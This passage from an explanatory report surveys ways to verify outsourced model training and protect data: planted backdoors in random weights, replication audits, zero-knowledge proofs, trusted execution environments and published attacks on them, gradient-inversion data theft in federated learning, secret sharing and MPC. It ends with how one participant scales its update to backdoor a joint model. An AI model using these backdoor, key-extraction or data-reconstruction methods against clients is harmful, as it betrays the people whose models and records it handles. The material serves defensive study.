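A rough count explains why the client can't tell that a vector was planted. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors of this type. For a randomly chosen one, the chance that a given row cancels to within a small fraction κ of its usual size is roughly κ, so the chance for all m rows is roughly κᵐ. About 2ⁿκᵐ vectors should therefore work, which is above 1 as long as κ is larger than about 2^(−n/m). So a random matrix with nothing planted in it already has vectors that cancel this well. Finding one from the matrix alone would mean solving lattice problems, whose difficulty also underlies the newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The trainer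 knows one because it picked z before the matrix.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove two bounds for large networks in which m is much smaller than n. One is on the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models, with all their weights visible. This distance limits how much any test can gain over guessing, whatever its computing power, and it is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The other bound is on the strength of the backdoor: the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap the trainer gets by adding z. It is at least of order

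αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

Here d is the number of layers and ε is any positive number. The activation function, a simple non-linear step after each layer, multiplies negative numbers by α, which lies between 0 and 1. The remaining factor, γ, limits how unevenly each later layer may stretch its inputs. Stronger compression makes the backdoor more powerful and harder to detect, but the other factors can cancel much of the gain. With the common choice of α = 0.01 and three layers, αᵈ is one in a million, and n/m has to reach about 20 to offset that.

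The demonstration is well below this. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small images of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so n/m is about 3 and √(m/n) is about 0.57. The bounds omit constants, so this is only a rough guide, but they seem to guarantee very little at that size. The researchers leave the exact statistical distance for future work.

They also tested a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The planted vector gave an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other search algorithms reached 0.03. By the count above, no vector would give an output much smaller than 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, in an honestly generated matrix of this shape, so somebody with unlimited computing power could recognise the planted matrix. The researchers find it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it.

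The theorem does not cover today's large language models, which learn their first layer (a table that turns each token into a list of numbers) instead of freezing a random matrix. They also compress information in later layers, which the second constraint rules out. Even an ordinary classifier with ten classes would probably break that constraint, so the clothing network produces a list of numbers describing each image instead of a class. Whether a similar backdoor is possible in a large language model is an open question.

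For the networks it does cover, the client can easily defend itself by drawing the first-layer matrix and checking that the returned model still contains it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which the client supplies the random numbers, or several servers generate them together, and the host proves that it used them. They add that this helps only a client who is buying computing power. A bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

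### Repeating part of the job elsewhere

A client that has an agreed procedure can ask several cloud companies to carry it out. Jia and colleagues divide a training job into short stretches of k steps. One cloud runs the whole job. The client chooses r of the stretches at random and sends the same starting parameters and instructions to other clouds, so that c clouds in total run each chosen stretch.

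Even honest clouds return slightly different models, because shuffling and hardware introduce small variations. A cloud that plants a backdoor has to train the model on a second task, which changes its behaviour more. To measure these differences, the client hides parts of some test inputs and compares how each model's answers change. The distances between honest models cluster tightly, so the client rejects the main cloud's model if its distances to the others don't fit that cluster.

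The researchers tested this in 15 runs, each with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, and every malicious server in a run used a different backdoor. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. The abstract reports the resulting 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified, but the one error was an honest server flagged as malicious, so the method detected all 120 malicious servers. Most of the tests used fairly small image classifiers, and one used a text classifier. The preferred way of comparing models works only for classifiers, so text-generating models would need a different one.

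The extra computation comes from the r·k·(c − 1) repeated steps. If the host tampers with only one step out of T, the chance that the client repeats that step is r·k/T. The extra computation, measured in full training runs, is therefore (c − 1) times the chance of catching the tampering. With eight clouds, a 50% chance of catching it takes 3.5 additional training runs. This is the worst case, since most backdoors take more than one step to plant and tend to fade if the host doesn't reinforce them.

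Eight is also about the smallest number of cloud servers with which the standard version of the method can tolerate dishonest ones. Jia and colleagues needed around six honest servers to get above 95% accuracy, whatever the total. They also assume that malicious servers don't cooperate. Servers that plant the same backdoor form their own cluster, and if there are as many of them as honest servers, the client may trust the wrong group. With only three servers, the client can send each one the same job five times, which worked when one of the three was malicious.

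Replication uses the division of work among companies to defend against tampering, but it would also put the hospitals' scans on the machines of eight companies instead of one. Each added company is another place where the scans can leak, and the formula doesn't include this risk.

### Checking a sample of the steps

With a single host, the client can demand records and check some of them. In the system that Xia and colleagues built for fine-tuning language models, the host records the loss and the size of the update at every step, and saves the full training state every few steps. At the end, the host commits to the whole record with a cryptographic fingerprint, so any later edit would be detectable. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the host has done this. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the computation from there, and compares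 the results.

If a run has 200 steps and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 5% when there is one bad step, 22.8% when there are five and 40.9% when there are ten. Replaying from a saved state also covers the steps between that state and the chosen step. For one pattern of five skipped updates, this raised the chance to 55%.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained for 100 steps with three planted violations. The random audit found one, a false report about the size of an update, and then stopped. Training took about 363 seconds and the audit about 145. The auditor also caught a false loss report and a skipped update when it was directed to the right steps. The researchers list backdoors as a threat, but their live tests with language models used only false reports, skipped updates and changed learning rates.

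The auditor can also concentrate on steps with unusual losses or updates. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the host had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. When the host had skipped updates, this method took 38% longer than random checking because the skipped steps didn't stand out in the records. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of each attack, which a real client would not have.

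The results have to match to the last bit, because a host could hide small changes inside any tolerance the auditor allowed. Ordinary training on graphics processors doesn't guarantee an exact match. Forcing the processors to compute reproducibly made training of the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor also needs the same type of processor, the same software, and access to the data and the model. A developer with no suitable machines would have to rent them, possibly from another company it can't fully trust.

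### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client check a computation without repeating it or seeing its private data. In the first training example, where θ moved from 1 to 1.8, the host would commit to the record and both values of θ by publishing fingerprints that fix them without revealing them. It would then prove that the hidden numbers satisfy the update rule. A proof of a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

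Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the length of training, its randomness, and each step's dependence on the state left by the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network tiny by current standards. They consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models with current techniques.

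Fine-tuning is easier, especially with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single LoRA steps, each using one training example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The client could check the result in under 4 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, 100 steps with 32 examples each would need about ten days of proving for their smallest model. Xia and colleagues trained a larger model for 100 steps in about six minutes.

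Akgul, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report much lower proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many extra parameters they trained. They combine the proofs of all steps into one 4.1-megabyte file, which a laptop checks in about 0.2 seconds. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would still take the host about two days at 17 seconds each. The two teams used different set-ups, so these figures don't show which method is faster.

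Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving the training by proving only the finished model's test score. The host commits to the model before the auditor picks the test texts, because a host that knew the texts in advance could train the model on them. The host then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof covers only the score, so a backdoored street-sign network would pass this check as easily as it passed the ordinary one.

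A proof of the training itself would rule out that network if the host had planted the backdoor by departing from the agreed data or program, but not if the agreed data was already poisoned. It would stop the backdoors that work through random numbers only if it also covered where those numbers came from.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't solve the hospitals' privacy problem. They keep the data and parameters secret from whoever checks the proof, but the host needs the scans in readable form to produce the proof.

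## Hardware protection on an untrusted host

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let the host train on the hospitals' scans without being able to read them, and it gives the hospitals signed evidence of which program ran. Mo and colleagues describe this as protecting data in use, on top of the usual encryption in storage and in transit. A TEE requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the hospitals have to trust the company that made the processor, and since 2025 researchers have defeated several TEE designs with cheap equipment, and one with software alone.

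### One scan's route through the machine

The developer might rent a confidential virtual machine from the cloud company. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, which lets one physical machine serve many customers. The host runs these virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's earlier design, SGX, isolates a single program, so its users have to trust only that program and the processor, as Duy and colleagues explain. Users of a confidential virtual machine must also trust a whole operating system, which may have flaws. The host can still switch the machine off, because none of these designs guarantees availability.

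As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the software it loads. The hospital needs to know which hash to expect, so someone it trusts must read the source code and compute the hash from it. If the developer wrote the program to copy scans to a hidden address and nobody noticed, the hash will still match. The measurement can also be incomplete. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite a 2025 attack in which the host inserts code into the virtual machine's operating system through hardware-description tables that the measurement doesn't cover.

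In remote attestation, the processor then signs a report containing the hash and the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in software). The hospital checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker. Anyone who steals a signing key can sign a report about a machine that has no protection.

Until now the cloud company has held only an encrypted copy of the scan. Once the report passes the check, the hospital sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only the measured program can read it. Ten hospitals may prefer to have a shared key-release service do this check, but its operator could then send the keys to the wrong machine.

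The program decrypts the scan and trains on it. If it also shuffles the records using random numbers from inside the TEE, the host can no longer damage the model by reordering them. But the host still sees how long the work takes, how much data moves and, on some processors, the encrypted memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the host can tell when a value recurs. One 2025 attack listed by Shen and Qin used such patterns to steal the inputs of neural networks running in a TEE. AMD has since added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

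Finally, the program encrypts the finished model and sends it to the developer. The host can delay or block the delivery, but it cannot read the model or change it unnoticed.

### Poisoned scans and revealing outputs

All of these steps can succeed and still produce a backdoored model. If one hospital adds a mark to some of its scans, the program trains on them as it does on the rest. The attestation remains valid because it describes the program, not the data. A company like Snoogle, which hides a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, would also pass attestation if it had written the program itself.

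The TEE can hinder a defence. If the hospitals use it to hide their scans from the developer as well as the host, nobody can inspect the scans for marks, so any screening has to be part of the measured program.

A TEE's isolation also does not protect its output, and both the model and its predictions can reveal something about the patients. Duy and colleagues therefore require both that the program respect data owners' privacy and that the finished model contain no traces that lead back to them. A TEE does not meet the second requirement. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change what an algorithm releases, can help meet it, with or without a TEE.

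### Adding a graphics processor

Training usually runs on graphics processors, so the scan has to leave the protected part of the main processor. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 to protect data on the graphics processor. The company publishes few details, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic.

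To provide this protection, the graphics processor needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The two agree on a secret and derive their encryption keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts the scan and places it in a buffer that the host can read. The graphics processor then copies the scan and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where it stays unencrypted. A firewall blocks the host from that region, and the memory chips are hard to probe because they sit inside the same package as the processor.

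Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading the H100's control registers from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 0.02% still did, or 1,042 fields, most of which have no public documentation.

The graphics processor has its own attestation. The virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates, queries an NVIDIA server to see whether any has been revoked, and compares the chip's measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA server. NVIDIA, which makes the chip, therefore also vouches for its identity and decides which measurements are correct.

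The researchers found that the host can read the labels and queue positions of commands, though not their contents. By changing the positions, it may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some commands. It can also estimate the size of larger transfers from timing. The researchers report no way for the host to read scans or parameters, but they could not examine the main route for such data because it runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software.

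### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one machine with the protection on and off. It had eight B200 processors, the generation after the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google's cloud.

| Study | Work | Cost of protection |
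|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Prediction with a 229-billion-parameter model, long answers, tuned software | About 1.5% less output on four processors, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight processors, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Prediction with an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor, unmodified software | 34% to 39% less output |
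| Asad and Grunseid | Training two models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters on eight processors | 13% and 11% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
| Wang and colleagues | Prediction with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on one processor | 15.0% and 17.5% less output; first token 21.8% and 27.8% later |

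(Wang and colleagues print output losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the protected speed instead of the unprotected one.)

The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from communication, and software can avoid much of it. On the B200, every command from the main processor to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One model needed around 185 commands for each step of prediction:

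185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That is close to the measured increase, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Recording a whole step in advance and submitting it as one command removes most of this overhead. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The 34% to 39% loss occurs because the graphics processor has to wait while each new token travels back to the main processor. A software patch that removes this wait reduced the loss on another model to around 1% or less in most tests.

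Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of their delays, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the two studies comes from software and how much from the older chip. H200 measurements in *EnclaveX* (2026) fit the same pattern, with a penalty that shrinks as batches and inputs get larger. Attestation did not increase prediction time.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they presumably benefit from low overhead figures, but their comparison is careful and they report the bad configurations too. A more important limit is that their training figures come from eight graphics processors in one machine. The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between the processors, which software cannot avoid. Confidential mode also blocks the direct network transfers that normally link graphics processors in different machines, and they did not measure the effect. That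 effect matters for the largest language models, which need many machines, but not for a tumour classifier, which would fit on one.

Even 24% is little compared with what zero-knowledge proofs or replication on other clouds can cost.

### Who is still on the list of attackers

If the hardware works as described, the cloud company's administrators, operating system and hypervisor can no longer read the scans or change the training, and neither can an intruder who has taken over the host's software. The hospitals and the author of the program remain possible attackers. The makers of both processors become possible attackers too, as does whoever checks the attestation reports and releases the keys.

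Threat models differ on physical access. Gu, Valdez and colleagues include physical access to the host but exclude sophisticated attacks such as cutting open a chip. Intel and AMD exclude more than that, as their replies to the attacks below show. Yet the cloud company's own technicians can open a server most easily, so a company whose software access is blocked can still get in by physically tampering with the machine.

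### Listening to the memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the host's operating system so that the target data is stored on the memory module being observed. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

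The attack exploits the repeating ciphertexts described earlier. To sign an attestation report, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. If each group has four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 look-ups. An attacker who has learned what each entry looks like when encrypted can watch which ones the processor fetches and recover the number four bits at a time. The attacker can then calculate the signing key from that number and the finished signature, so observing one signature is enough. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel adopted the simpler encryption to protect a terabyte.

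The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date status. With it, they could sign reports for SGX or TDX programs running with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it did not stop the attack because an interposer reads the memory directly.

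*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, lists NVIDIA's protection among those that TEE.fail defeats, although the researchers did not take a key from an NVIDIA chip. They forged the Intel report and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so the attested graphics processor was sound but was not the one running the workload.

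WireTap also costs under $1,000 and yields an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this takes 45 minutes. Battering RAM uses a device that costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it. The device changes memory traffic instead of only observing it. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, as The Hacker News (2025) reports.

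AMD and Intel do not accept these attacks as failures of their products. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). In a separate statement, Intel recommends an integrity mode on its recent server processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would presumably not stop the TEE.fail attack, which changes nothing in memory. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can replace the memory encryption in existing chips.

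How much this matters depends on the attacker. A lone technician would have to fit a device unnoticed and also control the server's operating system, which a well-run data centre can make difficult. A hosting company that had decided to cheat its customers would not face these obstacles, and a TEE is supposed to guard against exactly this kind of host.

### Stealing a root secret with software

Shen and Qin's own attack is harder to dismiss as out of scope, because it needs no physical access and AMD's threat model assumes a malicious host. It works on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, if the attacker controls the host's software and can rewrite its stored firmware.

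AMD derives each attestation key from a root secret s inside the chip. In simplified form, firmware version v (a number from 0 to 255) receives

s_v = H^(255−v)(s)

which means that the chip applies the hash function H to s 255 − v times. Version 11 gets s hashed 244 times and version 10 gets it hashed 245 times. Anyone with the value for version 11 can compute the one for version 10 by hashing once more, but nobody can run the hash backwards. A thief who breaks into old firmware therefore cannot sign as newer firmware, unless the thief gets s itself.

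Shen and Qin recovered s, a secret stored in fuses on an AMD chip. They loaded outdated firmware and used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They found that AMD had blocked reading the fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them, and being able to write to them was enough to recover s.

The theft undermines the usual remedy for flaws in a TEE, in which AMD releases new firmware and customers refuse any machine whose attestation report shows an older version. On a Milan processor, a host can now keep the flawed firmware and sign a report showing the newest version.

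AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the vulnerability from 2021. That answer is weak because the old flaw is in boot code that nobody can change after manufacture, and AMD's remedy relied on attestation to expose machines running outdated firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a cautious customer could refuse that generation.

### Neighbours on a shared graphics processor

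Other customers can also be a threat. NVIDIA's processors can be partitioned among customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that partitions on the GH200, a chip that combines a main processor with a graphics processor, still share the mechanism that moves frequently used data between the two processors' memories. A customer with no special privileges could time the movement of its own data to identify, with around 90% accuracy, which language model a neighbour was running, and to estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average.

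NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, since the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the link between the processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not need a shared link. The leak is coarse in that it does not include the text of a prompt.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more serious attack, in which an attacker's program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, then uses the errors to gain access to all of the graphics processor's memory. In a test against another program on the same card, it recovered a complete private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Google paid the researchers a bounty, and NVIDIA indicated it might update an existing advisory, according to CyberInsider.

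The key theft was on a desktop or workstation card, and *PAGE404* used ordinary partitions, so neither result shows confidential mode being broken. Gu, Valdez and colleagues gave their confidential virtual machine a whole graphics processor, so no other user shared the chip. This is safer for the hospitals, though a small job may not need a whole processor.

### What customers of a confidential service can check

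A customer can verify the signatures, hashes and firmware versions in an attestation report. It can inspect the program only if the author publishes the source code, and it has to trust NVIDIA's closed-source software without inspecting it.

A valid attestation report may also not be enough. Phala Network's dstack is a toolkit for running ordinary applications inside TDX. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications that rely on it, one of them a front end for a language model, without any protection and still passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. A user sending a confidential question to such a service could have checked all the available evidence and found nothing wrong.

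Since then, several services have started to add evidence of a machine's location, or to accept only listed processors they know are in secure buildings. Intel advises customers to find out who physically protects the machines they rely on, and says that owners can use a processor's certificates to show which machines they control. The hospitals must therefore trust the cloud company again, at least to guard its servers from its own technicians.

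## Joint training without pooling the data

The hospitals could avoid relying on the cloud company's hardware or technicians by keeping the scans on their own machines. In federated learning, each data owner trains the model on its own records and sends a server only the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a joint model. This protects the scans only partly, because an update can reveal the records used to compute it. Cryptography can hide the updates from the server, but then the server cannot check them for poisoning.

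### One round of federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe a round with this formula:

G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

The server sends the joint model's parameters, G, to m of the n participants. Each trains the model on its own records, gets new parameters Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G. The server sums the differences, multiplies the sum by η/n, where η is a learning rate for the joint model, and adds the result to G to get the new joint model G′. If η equals n/m, G′ is the plain average of the local models.

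Suppose all ten hospitals take part, η is 1, and the model has one parameter, which starts at 1. Nine hospitals each move it to 1.8. The tenth, which treats different patients, moves it to 2.8. The ten updates average 0.9, so the joint parameter becomes 1.9, and the server sends this value out for the next round. Common image and word-prediction models need up to 10,000 such rounds.

In the simplest version, each participant takes a single step of gradient descent. Its update is the gradient times a learning rate that everyone knows, so anyone who sees a hospital's update can calculate its gradient.

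### Why a gradient can reveal a record

In the first training example, a person who saw one parameter move from 1 to 1.8 could narrow down the record but not identify it. Most layers also have biases, parameters that the model adds whatever the input is, and a bias supplies the missing information. A unit in a linear layer calculates w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with this output, the gradients for one record are

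weight gradient = δx, bias gradient = δ

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input x. For example, if the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, the input was (2, 5). The attacker does not need to know the label or the prediction.

Training on several records at once weakens this. If the batch also contains a second record, (4, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.1, the summed weight gradients are (1.0, 1.6) and the summed bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4), which is three quarters of the first record plus one quarter of the second and matches neither patient's record.

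A malicious server can undo the mixing by choosing the parameters it sends out. Many networks use units that output zero, and have zero gradients, whenever w·x + b is negative. Suppose the server gives two units the same weights, (1, 0), but biases of −1 and −3. The first unit responds to both records, and the second only to (4, 1). If the server also sets the later layers so that both units affect the prediction equally, it can subtract the second unit's gradients from the first's. That leaves a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives (2, 5) again.

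The server doesn't know in advance which biases will separate the records, so it has to search. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, attacked a client that trained a small network on 2,048 income records, using all of them in every round. With 1,000 units to set, the server recovered every record within 11 rounds. Their method also tests whether the server has isolated a single record. After four rounds, an earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 genuine records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart. Such a test matters most for tables of numbers, where a false record looks as plausible as a real one.

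The attack assumes that clients use whatever parameters they receive. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* points out that clients may expose a malicious server by inspecting the model. Inspection should work against this attack, since every unit in the first layer has the same weights. But a server may not need to send suspicious parameters. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server follows the protocol but chooses a model design with added trainable parameters for the positions of image patches. These parameters make the clients' images easier to recover, but they also improve the model's performance, so a client that inspected the model would find a reasonable design.

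### Attacks on realistic models

An honest-but-curious server can already recover short texts from a modern language model's gradients. The model turns each token into a vector, and a layer's gradient is built from multiples of these vectors. If the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the gradient confines the vectors to a small part of the space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a guessed vector until it lies close to that part, then does the same for the next position in the text. After finding a vector for every position, it replaces each with the nearest token.

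The test used Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and texts of 16 tokens. The table shows the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, where 100 is a perfect match, when the client adds different amounts of random noise to its gradient.

| Texts in the update | No noise | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
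| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

An earlier attack, DAGER, did almost as well without noise but recovered nothing at any of these noise levels. Clients could also add more noise than the table shows. In a separate test, the model's accuracy hardly suffered until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which Kalikman and colleagues report attack results. A hospital would also normally use much more data in one update than eight texts of 16 tokens.

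Images seem harder to recover. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual method, in which the attacker starts from a random image and changes it until its gradient matches the client's. Each update came from a single image, and the attacker knew the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and with two images in the update the result was close to noise. In some of the other models, many different images seem to produce almost the same gradient.

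Most of these researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, but they are clear about the limits of their result. They tried one target image per setting and did not let the attacker use a model trained on similar images. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. The hospitals therefore can't assume their tumour classifier is safe.

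Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct the other's private information, and the project was not extended. The regulator has since become more favourable to such methods, provided that their users assess the risks. The project used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images don't apply to it.

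Experiments now support the regulator's concern about fellow participants, at least for text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary client that never sees another client's update. It compares the joint model before and after a round to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution. In some language models, the remaining gradient directly shows which tokens the other clients used. The attacker assembles these tokens into candidate sentences and calculates the gradient each would have produced. If a sentence's gradient fits the remaining gradient, the attacker accepts the sentence, subtracts its gradient, and repeats the search on what is left.

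In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 movie-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. The 128 sentences held up to 2,048 tokens in all, while the model's vectors have 768 dimensions. The earlier attacks that the researchers tried recovered no sentence exactly when tokens outnumbered dimensions.

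The attack works fully only on one family of model designs, which includes Pythia and GPT-J. It also fails when the average covers too much text. On emails, it recovered every sentence at length limits of up to 48 tokens but far fewer at 96. A third of the sentences it accepted at 96 tokens were wrong, although the abstract gives the precision as 100%.

Limiting the size of the gradients did not protect the clients, but every level of added noise stopped the attack completely. That protection may not last, because noise had also stopped DAGER completely until Kalikman and colleagues found a less brittle way to use the same information.

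### Secret sharing and secure aggregation

Secret sharing lets several servers calculate with numbers that none of them can read. To share the number 42 among three servers, a hospital picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 17 and 88. It then chooses the third so that all three add up to 42 modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts:

17 + 88 + 38 = 143 = 101 + 42

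Each server gets one share. Any two shares reveal nothing about the secret, because every possible secret remains equally likely. The shares 17 and 88 add up to 4 modulo 101, but the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different secret.

The servers can add secrets without reconstructing them. Suppose a second hospital splits 30 into 50, 60 and 21. Working modulo 101, each server adds the two shares it holds, which gives 67, 47 and 59. These add up to 72, the sum of 42 and 30, and no server has seen either number. Real systems use a far larger modulus and turn fractions into whole numbers by multiplying by a fixed factor.

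Secure aggregation applies this idea to federated learning. Each hospital splits its update into shares, the servers add the shares, and only the total becomes public. Other versions need just one server, because pairs of participants mask their updates with random numbers that cancel in the sum.

Secure aggregation stops an attacker that needs to see one hospital's update, but not one that can work from the total, as the client in Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments did. With only two participants, as in the Swedish project, it hides neither one's update from the other, since each can subtract its own from the total. Shrikanth and colleagues conclude that aggregation alone does not guarantee privacy.

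### Training under multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) extends secret sharing from sums to any calculation. The parties learn the agreed result and nothing else about one another's inputs. In training, the hospitals can split the scans themselves into secret shares distributed among a few servers, which carry out every step of gradient descent on the shares. The finished model can stay in shares too, so no single server ever holds it.

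Multiplication is the difficult part because the product of two shared numbers, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ and b₁ + b₂ + b₃, has nine terms, and a server with only a₁ and b₁ can calculate just one of them. A common protocol therefore gives each of three servers two shares of every number. The server with the first and second shares calculates a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and the other two cover the remaining six terms. The three results are shares of the product. The servers mask these with random numbers that sum to zero, and each passes its result to a neighbour so that each again holds two shares. Two shares of a number still reveal nothing about it, but any two servers could recover all the data by combining their shares.

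MPC replaces trust in a chip maker with trust that the servers' operators will not collude. Its protection comes from dividing the pipeline, so it works only if different parties run the servers.

Messages between the servers make joint training slow and use a lot of bandwidth. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained a network with about 135,000 parameters on small pictures of clothing. With three servers, one of them honest-but-curious, each pass through the data took 565 seconds and 155 gigabytes of traffic. Ten passes would take about 94 minutes and 1.5 terabytes. With four servers, one of which may be malicious, ten passes would take almost four hours.

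Simpler calculations are more practical. *On Privacy-Preserved Machine Learning Using Secure Multi-Party Computing* (Mudannayake, Indika and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that simulated several Chicago hospitals sorting more than two million patients by risk in just over seven minutes. But the paper lists models with billions of parameters as an open problem.

### Poison that nobody can inspect

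In federated learning, the hospitals don't send their scans to the developer, so it can't look for suspicious marks in them. The developer sees only the hospitals' model updates or, with secure aggregation, only the sum of those updates.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that one participant can replace the joint model with its own backdoored model. Suppose the joint parameter has settled at 3, so that honest hospitals return updates close to 0, and an attacker wants it to be 5. The attacker sends an update of 20, ten times the change it wants. The server divides the sum of the updates by ten, and the parameter becomes about 5. To replace the whole model, the attacker trains a model with a backdoor and sends its difference from the joint model, scaled up in the same way.

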